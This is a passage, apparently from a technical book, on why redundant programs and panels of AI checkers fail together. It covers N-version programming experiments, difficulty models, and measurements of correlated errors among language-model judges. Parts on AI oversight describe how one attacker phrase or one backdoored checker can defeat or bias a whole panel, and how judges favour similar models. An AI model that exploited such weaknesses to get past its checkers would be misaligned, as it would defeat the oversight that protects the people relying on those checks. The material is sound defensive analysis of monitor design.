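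The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some coincidences would occur even among independent programs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probabilities that none fails on an input, that exactly one fails, and that two or more fail are

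P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × the sum of all the pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Over n inputs, independence predicts about nP coincidences. If the actual number is K, the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures how far K is from the prediction, in standard deviations. The programs' failure rates imply about 126 coincidences, a tenth of the actual number. This gives a z of 100.51, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

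About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Shared teachers don't explain the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed, because each appeared in programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

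Similar faults didn't always make programs fail on the same inputs, however. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail because of it.

### The objections and the reply

Avizienis and three former students criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

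The critics said that their own experiment at UCLA had produced a different result. Six teams there wrote flight-control software in six languages, and of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults. As the cosine mistake shows, the same fault can make programs fail on different inputs, and unrelated faults can make them fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates and had not tested independence. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested independence on 20 programs from four universities, written with a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected it.

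Critics also complained that students had written poor programs without a prescribed method. But UCLA's programmers were students too, and the programs in one of its earlier experiments had failed on 27 per cent of inputs, although those inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. A stricter process might still reduce coincident failures, as the critics claimed. Knight and Leveson replied that showing this would require comparing processes on the same application, which nobody had done.

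Knight and Leveson's six-page specification seems to have left more room for diversity than UCLA's 64-page one, though the critics also thought it left too little. Their specification was short because it said what to compute but not how, while UCLA's prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left its programmers fewer choices.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote goes wrong only if the faulty programs give similar wrong answers, because otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a flight computer, but a payment system can stop and ask a person. Still, Joseph's distinction helps little when checkers can only approve or block, because any two wrong verdicts on the same payment are identical.

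Bishop's later *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) gives a better reason for caution. It suggests that the interceptor program may be close to a worst case because it combines so many conditions with "or". The combined result is true whenever any condition is true, so an error in one condition shows only when all the others are false.

Suppose internal errors become visible on only a tenth of inputs, and two programs each have an unrelated internal error on 1 per cent of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million. But the errors become visible on the same tenth of inputs for both programs, so both fail on ten in a million. The same applies to payment checkers that block a payment if it shows any of several warning signs. A bug in a checker's test for one sign matters only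 for frauds that show no other sign, and other checkers' bugs matter on those same frauds.

Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless, though people often cite them for it. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) paired each Virginia program with each Irvine program in the published data. On average, both programs in a pair failed on about 11 inputs in a million, which is 30 times as many as independence predicts but 64 times fewer than the average single program. Votes among three programs were also much more reliable on average than single programs. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, and that a company gets one particular trio rather than the average.

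### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains why separate work isn't enough. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on x. If two teams work entirely separately, the probability that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

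E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the value expected if the checkers fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose checkers miss ordinary frauds 1 per cent of the time, and these make up 90 per cent of all frauds. The other 10 per cent are clever ones that any checker misses half the time. The average miss rate is

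0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9 per cent,

so independence predicts that two checkers will both miss 0.35 per cent of frauds. In fact they both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5 per cent,

which is seven times as many. The checkers have no contact and share no parts. But if the first checker has missed a fraud, it is probably a clever one, so the chance that the second also misses it rises from 5.9 to about 43 per cent.

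Majority voting helps very little here. Two or more of three checkers miss 5.0 per cent of frauds, compared with 5.9 per cent for one checker and 1.0 per cent if the three checkers' errors were independent. Adding more checkers doesn't help, because a majority vote still has an even chance of missing a clever fraud. Letting any one checker block the payment works better. With three checkers, only 1.3 per cent of frauds get past all of them, and each further checker roughly halves that.

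A designer can rarely put real numbers into this formula, because estimating θ takes many programs written for the same job. *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, by Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, estimates θ from such a collection, but a company starting a new project doesn't have one. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that multiplying two programs' failure rates can't be relied on to give the pair's failure rate, so the pair itself has to be measured.

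### Methods that find different cases hard

The model assumes that all the teams find the same inputs hard. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption. If one team uses method A and the other method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail is

E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

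Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose the second checker also misses half the frauds in its hardest tenth, but that tenth is different from the first checker's. Perhaps the first is bad at spotting altered account numbers and the second at spotting inflated prices. Each still misses 5.9 per cent of frauds on its own, but only 0.11 per cent get past both, compared with 2.5 per cent when they found the same frauds hard. With a third checker that is equally weak on yet another tenth, a majority vote misses 0.32 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent when all three share the same weakness.

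There is some evidence that such differences occur in real programs. After an experiment on a nuclear reactor's protection system, researchers switched individual faults on and off in pairs of programs and counted how often both programs failed together. Bishop reports that some pairs of faults coincided far more often than independent faults would, and others far less often. Some pairs never coincided, because one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

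Designers usually can't tell beforehand which inputs a method will make hard. But mixing methods is a reasonable gamble anyway, because of a general inequality:

E[θA × θB] ≤ √(E[θA²] × E[θB²]).

Suppose two programs written with method A would fail together on 0.1 per cent of inputs, and two written with method B on 10 per cent. One program from each method would then fail together on at most 1 per cent. A designer who knew that A was so much better would use it twice, but one who didn't know would mix the methods to avoid the risk of 10 per cent. Popov and colleagues likewise conclude that deliberately imposing different methods limits the worst case when nobody knows how reliable each method will be.

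### What one shared cause does to three checkers

Shared parts, such as a text-extraction tool, also make checkers fail together, and how much this matters depends on the voting rule. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of bad outputs, and a tenth of those misses come from a cause that affects all three at once. The shared cause then makes all three miss 1 per cent of bad outputs. On the other 99 per cent, each checker must miss about 9.1 per cent independently for its total to stay at 10. The probability that all three miss is therefore

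0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1 per cent.

| Bad outputs missed by | Independent misses | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three checkers | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| At least two of the three | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The shared cause raises the miss rate elevenfold under the strictest rule, which lets any one checker block an output. Under a majority vote the miss rate rises by less than a fifth, because most of the misses there come from two checkers missing the same case by chance. Adding a fourth checker exposed to the same cause can't bring either miss rate below 1 per cent.

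### Programs written by language models

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply development costs. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used these agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, the same number of acceptance tests and a million new random inputs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests.

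The programs again failed together more often than independence predicts, on 429 inputs instead of 115. Most of the faulty programs made errors in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many used the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter already contains the third point. This mistake appeared in programs written by different agents and in different languages.

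Ron and colleagues also took majority votes within every possible trio of the programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they regard as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But this comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single programs' failures. Without it, the single programs averaged 173 failures.

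The share of flawless results rose less, from 56 per cent of single programs to 68 per cent of trios. The trios that failed averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. Voting removed the mistakes that one program made alone but had almost no effect on the one that programs shared. All 11 admitted programs that OpenAI's Codex wrote were flawless. A company that chose Codex would have gained nothing from a vote, but it could not have known this beforehand.

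Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding solutions that failed a few basic tests, the researchers simulated majority votes among the rest and divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have produced.

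| What the three programs had in common | Share of the possible gain when it was the same | When it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped the most, while changing the prompt hardly helped, even though one style of prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Overall, voting raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 per cent to 90 per cent with three programs and 91 per cent with five. The best combination of two models reached 97 per cent, but its stronger member reached 98 per cent alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise measuring the best single model before using several. They left out the largest models, which would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. The stronger models in the study shared fewer failures with other models but still tended to repeat their own.

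### What a designer can vary

Programs and checkers all start from a specification of what is correct, so a mistake in it can reach every one of them. In a German experiment on reactor protection that Bishop reviews, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing removed the coding mistakes more easily. Giving each team its own specification might help, but the specifications may then contradict each other. Bishop prefers one good specification, ideally in a fairly formal notation, with every correction sent to all the teams. In a later flight-control experiment that followed this procedure and tested more thoroughly, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing, and the average trio of programs was about 13 times as reliable as a single program. Bishop puts the gain in NASA's 20-program experiment at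 only four times. For AI checkers, the specification is the policy in their prompts. If it doesn't cover suppliers with two bank accounts, three different models may well fill the gap in the same way.

Separate teams can't copy each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same ones. One of Knight and Leveson's programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that programmer's software had failures that coincided with those of a program written 3,000 miles away by a student with no professional experience. Separation can also make some mistakes harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

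Writing checkers in different programming languages does not reliably make them fail on different cases. Bishop found little connection between language and common faults. Ron and colleagues could compare 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different algorithms probably helps more. For example, a program that searched for the smallest circle by trial and error would not have made the common geometrical mistake, whatever its language.

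If the evidence from code-writing carries over to checking, models from three vendors make a better trio than three copies of one model with different instructions. The choice of vendors also matters. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the pair of models whose failures overlapped least achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain with three programs, while some pairs of weak models achieved very little.

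Checkers that run the same program can still fail on different cases if they receive different data. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs on which the interceptor programs had failed. The programs failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault. Altering the input works for faults that depend on an exact value, such as a rounding error at a boundary. A payment checker could read the invoice once as a scanned image and once as extracted text, which might expose a misread digit but not a false digit that the forger had put in both.

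Different timing helps with faults that depend on the state of the machine. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. One copy could carry on after 82 per cent of software failures, because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. Regular restarts help in a similar way, by clearing out whatever has accumulated in memory. Neither method would fix a logic error that depends only on the input. Using different processors, as Airbus and Boeing both do, guards against design faults in the chips, but it doesn't prevent a model's errors in interpreting an invoice, which would be the same on any chip.

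### Differences that an attacker has to overcome

Engineers can sometimes design checkers so that no attack of a given type can defeat them all. An N-variant system runs two or more variants of one program on the same input, and a monitor compares their behaviour. For example, if the variants use memory addresses that never overlap, an attack that depends on a particular address can succeed in at most one of them. The others crash or behave differently, and the monitor stops the system. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, every attack of that type is harmless to at least one method.

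That guarantee covers only attacks that depend on the built-in difference. A forged invoice doesn't depend on memory addresses, so both variants would accept it. Stopping the system also lets an attacker shut it down by breaking just one variant.

A system with dynamic heterogeneous redundancy keeps a pool of differently built components, has several of them do each job, and rotates the selection over time. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the underlying idea to AI judges that look for harmful answers. It tests all 20 possible trios from a pool of six fairly weak models, with each trio voting on the answers of five other models. Depending on the model that wrote them, flagged answers were up to 16 times as likely to be harmful as answers in general. For some models, mixed trios raised fewer false alarms than three copies of one judge. The paper recommends the method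 for sorting answers by risk, not as a complete safeguard. Its comparison of trios is much better evidence about which judges to combine than about the benefit of rotating them.

Rotation can help or hurt, depending on whether the attacker already has a forgery that beats the fixed trio. Suppose a forged invoice fools two of six checkers. Four of the 20 possible trios contain both, so a randomly drawn trio passes the forgery one time in five. If the company used a fixed trio that included both, the attacker could reuse the forgery every week, whereas under rotation it would fail four times out of five. But if the fixed trio would have rejected the forgery, rotation lets the attacker resubmit it until a trio with both checkers is drawn, so a limit on resubmissions becomes more important.

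## Measuring how independent AI checkers are

To find out whether three models will miss the same bad payments, a company has to run all three on payments whose correct verdicts it already knows and compare their mistakes. It can't tell from the vendors' names.

### A test with known answers

The test has five steps:

1. Collect cases with known correct verdicts. They should resemble the real work and include plenty of bad outputs, which for payments means past frauds and realistic invented ones.
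2. Run every checker on every case without showing it the others' verdicts. Record a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one.
3. For each pair of checkers, calculate the correlation between their two lists of errors.
4. If more than two answers are possible, count how often two checkers that are both wrong give the same wrong answer.
5. Compare the panel's error rate with that of its best member. Pick the best member on one half of the cases and compare on the other half, because the winner on any one set of cases has usually been a little lucky.

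If two checkers err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both err on the same case with probability d, the correlation is

φ = (d − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation between two checkers' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers are wrong on exactly the same cases. Suppose each checker misses 100 of 1,000 bad payments, and 40 of those misses are the same payments. Independent checkers would share only about ten misses. The correlation is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.33.

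The company should do this separately for good and bad payments, because language models can be much worse at judging one than the other. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that models accepted more than 96 per cent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 per cent of bad ones. Suppose two checkers wrongly flag 4 per cent of good outputs and miss 75 per cent of bad ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. The correlation between their errors is 0 within each group but 0.53 on an equal mixture of good and bad outputs, because both checkers are far more likely to be wrong when the output is bad.

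Even with a correlation of 0, these checkers wouldn't make a good panel, because each misses more than half of the bad outputs and a majority vote would miss even more. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, majority voting among 14 models lowered the worst-case error only from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent. Rejecting an output whenever at least four of the 14 objected lowered that error to 2.8 per cent.

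### Why agreement is a poor measure

How often two checkers agree is a poor measure of their independence, even though it can be counted without an answer key. Accurate checkers agree on most cases because both are right. The two in the example above agree on 880 of the 1,000 bad payments, but independent checkers with the same error rates would still agree on 820. Two checkers that are each right 99 per cent of the time must agree on at least 98 per cent of cases, even if they never fail together.

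Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For the two payment checkers, this is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. It equals φ here because the checkers are equally accurate.

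Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. One model may be 51 per cent sure that a payment is good and another 49 per cent sure, so their verdicts differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. When a company has only "approve" and "block" verdicts without probabilities, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency, so the simpler formula is enough.

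### The effective number of votes

Three checkers have three pairwise correlations, and nine have 36. A formula from survey statistics combines these correlations into one number. Pollsters need it because members of one family tend to answer alike, so interviewing ten of them reveals less than interviewing ten strangers.

If n votes are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/n. If the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

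effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For checkers, ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine checkers with a ρ of 0.44 count as 9/4.52, or 1.99, independent votes. Three count as 1.6 and a hundred as 2.24. Adding more checkers with the same correlation brings the total closer to 1/ρ, which is 2.27 here, but never above it.

This number measures how much an average of the votes would vary, not the error rate under a particular rule. In the earlier example where a tenth of each checker's misses had a shared cause, ρ is only 0.09, so three checkers count as about 2.5 votes. Even so, all three missed a bad output eleven times as often as independent checkers would. A company that lets any one checker block a payment should therefore also count the cases that every checker misses.

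### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli, who works at Apple, applied the formula to nine language models that judge text. The models came from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, Mistral Large 3 from Mistral, and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek. Much stronger models have come out since.

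The main tasks came from three collections of short texts called MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In the first two, the judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each collection. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. In a fourth task, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two replies to a prompt, and the correct answers are fixed.

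To predict how well independent judges would do, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each answer, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently at those rates and took the majority.

| Task | Effective votes | Nine judges, majority | Best single judge | Independent votes, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
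| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three sentence tasks, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of independent voting. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. However, someone without an answer key couldn't have known which judge was best, and Qwen was best on MNLI while Claude was best on RewardBench.

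Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1 per cent) were wrong. Unanimous answers from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

Some of these errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people polled had chosen the "correct" label. But the correlation was highest, at 0.44, on RewardBench, whose answers don't depend on a poll.

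Kohli attributes only 6.8 per cent of the MNLI shortfall to shared difficulty, or 13.5 per cent when using ten levels of difficulty instead of three. Both figures are probably too low, because Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree, and different items may be hard for models. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of hard inputs could therefore account for much of the rest.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' answers more random left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and made the panel less accurate. Adding judges raised the effective number only a little. The average trio counted as 1.69 votes and the best trio as 1.95, close to the figure for all nine judges. For six of the nine, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI.

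Kohli then tried three cleverer ways of combining the votes. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. It recovered about a tenth of the shortfall on AlphaNLI but did worse than a plain majority on MNLI. The second gave accurate judges more weight and changed almost nothing. The third chose weights from the correlations. It recovered a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 per cent. Although the last two methods used the answer key to set the weights, the best single judge still beat all three on every task except MNLI. If most of the judges make the same mistake, their votes contain little information for correcting it.

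More judges didn't help in a larger study either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on items from the same three collections and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When they measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion instead of the most common label, the same 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people by one measure and 4.2 to 6.5 by another. An effective number therefore means little without a definition of what counts as an error.

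### Supplier, size and accuracy

Using models from different developers gave Kohli's panel little independence. On MNLI, the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60, but so was the least correlated pair, Gemini and Llama 4 Scout at 0.16. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel of nine provided, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

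Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's HELM and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

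They then estimated how much each feature added to the rate at which two models shared wrong answers. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points. But two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 points, having the same underlying architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Models of similar size also shared more wrong answers. So separate suppliers help somewhat, but a company that buys the three most accurate models on the market may lose much of that benefit.

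This kind of test can also expose a hidden connection between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 3,000 HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. A buyer who got that result would have reason to ask whether the products share a model.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA and also found that similarity rose steadily with accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and they don't know what does. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so a company should measure the models it intends to buy.

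A test on open-weight models suggests that knowing which supplier made each checker is a poor substitute for measuring how independent the checkers are. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a model from Google's Gemma family and the larger of two Qwen models made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that the Gemma model would share fewer errors with a Qwen model than another Qwen would.

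### When a mixed panel beats its best member

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models and counted how often a majority vote was more accurate than the trio's best member.

| Test | Trios | Trios that beat their best member | Average change from using the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 4,060 | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
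| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1,540 | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue (questions that need several documents) | 1,140 | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

In every trio, the best member got at least one question wrong that another member got right. But a majority vote can correct such an error only if both of the other members answer correctly.

The condition for a vote to win is exact. Let D be the share of cases on which two members are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F the share on which all three are wrong. The majority's error rate is

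3D − 2F,

because adding up the three pairs counts each case of triple failure three times instead of once. The vote wins if this is lower than the best member's error rate.

Correlated errors raise D, but a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent. If three independent checkers err 5, 20 and 20 per cent of the time, the majority errs 5.6 per cent of the time, slightly more than the best checker alone. If all three err 5 per cent of the time, the majority errs only 0.7 per cent of the time. A vote works best when its members are similarly accurate and rarely fail on the same cases. The most accurate models are similarly accurate but tend to share errors, while weaker models that fail on different cases may be too inaccurate to help.

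That tension also makes it risky to choose members by their diversity scores. Donghwan Kim examined one such score, the share of cases that two models don't both get right, and found that it had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with their average inaccuracy. Choosing the most "diverse" trio would therefore largely mean choosing the worst models. The effective number of votes has the same weakness. Suppose three payment checkers each err 10 per cent of the time and their errors have correlations of 0.33, so they count as 1.8 votes. Replacing one of them with a coin toss raises the effective number to about 2.5, because the coin's errors are unrelated to those of the other two. The vote would then be wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as either remaining checker alone.

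Several results that favour mixed panels come from easier comparisons than one with the single best model. A well-known 2024 study found that panels of smaller models did better than single large judges, but Kohli points out that it compared the panels with the average judge, not the best one. Li and colleagues improved panels of five and seven models by replacing at most two members. They removed models that ranked in the top six for accuracy but duplicated one another, and added models ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and their measure of diversity rose by 25 to 56 per cent. This is good evidence against filling a panel from the top of a leaderboard, but they compared their panels with panels of the most accurate models, not with the single best model.

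*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, compared all ten trios from a pool of five judges on 243 samples. The two most accurate trios each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the paper credits to the variety of vendors. But in some lower-ranked trios, an older or smaller model from a vendor already represented had replaced a strong one. GPT-4o, for example, is much weaker than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both in the top trio. The ranking could therefore reflect the accuracy of the individual models as much as the mix of vendors.

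*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested letting groups of models replace a single judge's verdicts. The group whose errors least resembled the judge's, with an error consistency of 0.34, added 10 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, while the most similar group, at 0.65, added 3. This supports comparing models' errors before choosing a second opinion, although the evidence comes from only six groups and two judges. Even the best combination, with 186 correct verdicts, only matched a smaller judge working alone.

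If accuracy is the only aim, a company with one clearly superior checker should usually use that checker alone. It may still want three, either to withstand the capture of one or to let any one of them block a payment. Letting any one block a payment makes use of problems that only one checker finds, which a majority vote would ignore.

### One AI checking another

Many businesses use a second model as a checker without measuring how independent it is of the first. Woollacott describes a survey by the research company GWI in which 81 per cent of UK business leaders said AI was an everyday tool for them. The survey also found that 56 per cent had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, and 26 per cent reported financial losses as a result. These figures don't show whether cross-checking made such errors more or less likely.

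The correlation gives a rough idea of how much a second model adds. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and one checks the other by answering the same questions itself. If their errors were independent, the second model would repeat 10 per cent of the first one's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.44, it repeats about half and catches the rest. That makes the check worth having, as long as nobody treats the second model's agreement as proof that an answer is right.

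Checkers may also be lenient towards models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen scored 41 per cent and the Llama 51 per cent. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, even after adjusting for their accuracy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family.

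The company should therefore include the agent that drafts the payment in its correlation test. If the agent misreads a certain invoice format, the company should avoid a checker that misreads it in the same way. Using a different model as a checker is still likely to be better than not using one. *Trust as a Trajectory Property* (Yu, 2026) reports a small experiment in which accuracy fell from 88 to 56 per cent when models criticised their own answers, and checking by other models brought it back to 90 per cent.

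### What a low correlation can't show

Good checkers make few errors, which makes it hard to measure how correlated those errors are. Suppose each of two checkers misses 1 per cent of bad payments. In a test of 1,000 bad payments, each will miss about ten. If their errors are independent, they will probably share none of those misses, and if the correlation is 0.1, they will share about one. A company can't tell from one such test which kind of pair it has, although the correlated pair will miss the same bad payment eleven times as often. Kohli's estimates settled after 200 to 300 items, but the judges in that study were wrong on about a third of them. A company with better checkers needs many more bad cases, or harder ones.

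Attackers cause a more basic problem because they can use cases that the test doesn't include. Suppose a certain phrase in an invoice makes all three checkers approve it, and no test invoice contains that phrase. The measured correlation could be 0, and the checkers would still fail together on every invoice the attacker sends with that phrase. A forged document that all three rely on has the same effect. A high correlation on ordinary frauds is a good reason to reject a trio, but a low one is little evidence that the trio can withstand deliberate attacks.

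The test can't reveal a captured checker either, because the errors of a model with a hidden trigger may look as independent as any other model's until an attacker uses the trigger. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that a single corrupted judge can bias a standard panel's score without limit. A fixed scale limits the bias, but it can still be large. If three checkers rate a payment's risk from 0 to 10 and the company averages their ratings, one captured checker can lower the average by more than three points.

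## Keeping one tampered source from reaching every checker

As the forged invoice showed, even checkers from different suppliers can fail together if they all read the same e-mail. This danger adds to the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found among separately built models. A designer can divide the evidence so that one tampered item reaches only one checker. If that isn't possible, the designer can at least limit what a misled checker can do.

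### What shared reading does to a panel

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of up to eight language models as reviewers of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, using the recorded human reviews and final decisions. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their combined reviews missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that humans raised.

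Nine models then read each paper's reviews and decided whether to accept it. Newsroom America describes one paper that the conference had rejected but all nine models recommended accepting when they read AI-written reviews. When they read the human reviews, a majority agreed with the conference. Across the experiment, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 per cent of submissions when they read AI reviews and 5.8 per cent when they read human reviews.

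Nobody had tampered with those reviews, but they left things out, and nine adjudicators who rely on them can no more weigh a flaw that none of the reviews mentions than one can. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had based its decisions on them, and those decisions aren't always right. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, such as using more varied models and discouraging conformity. None of the remedies both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

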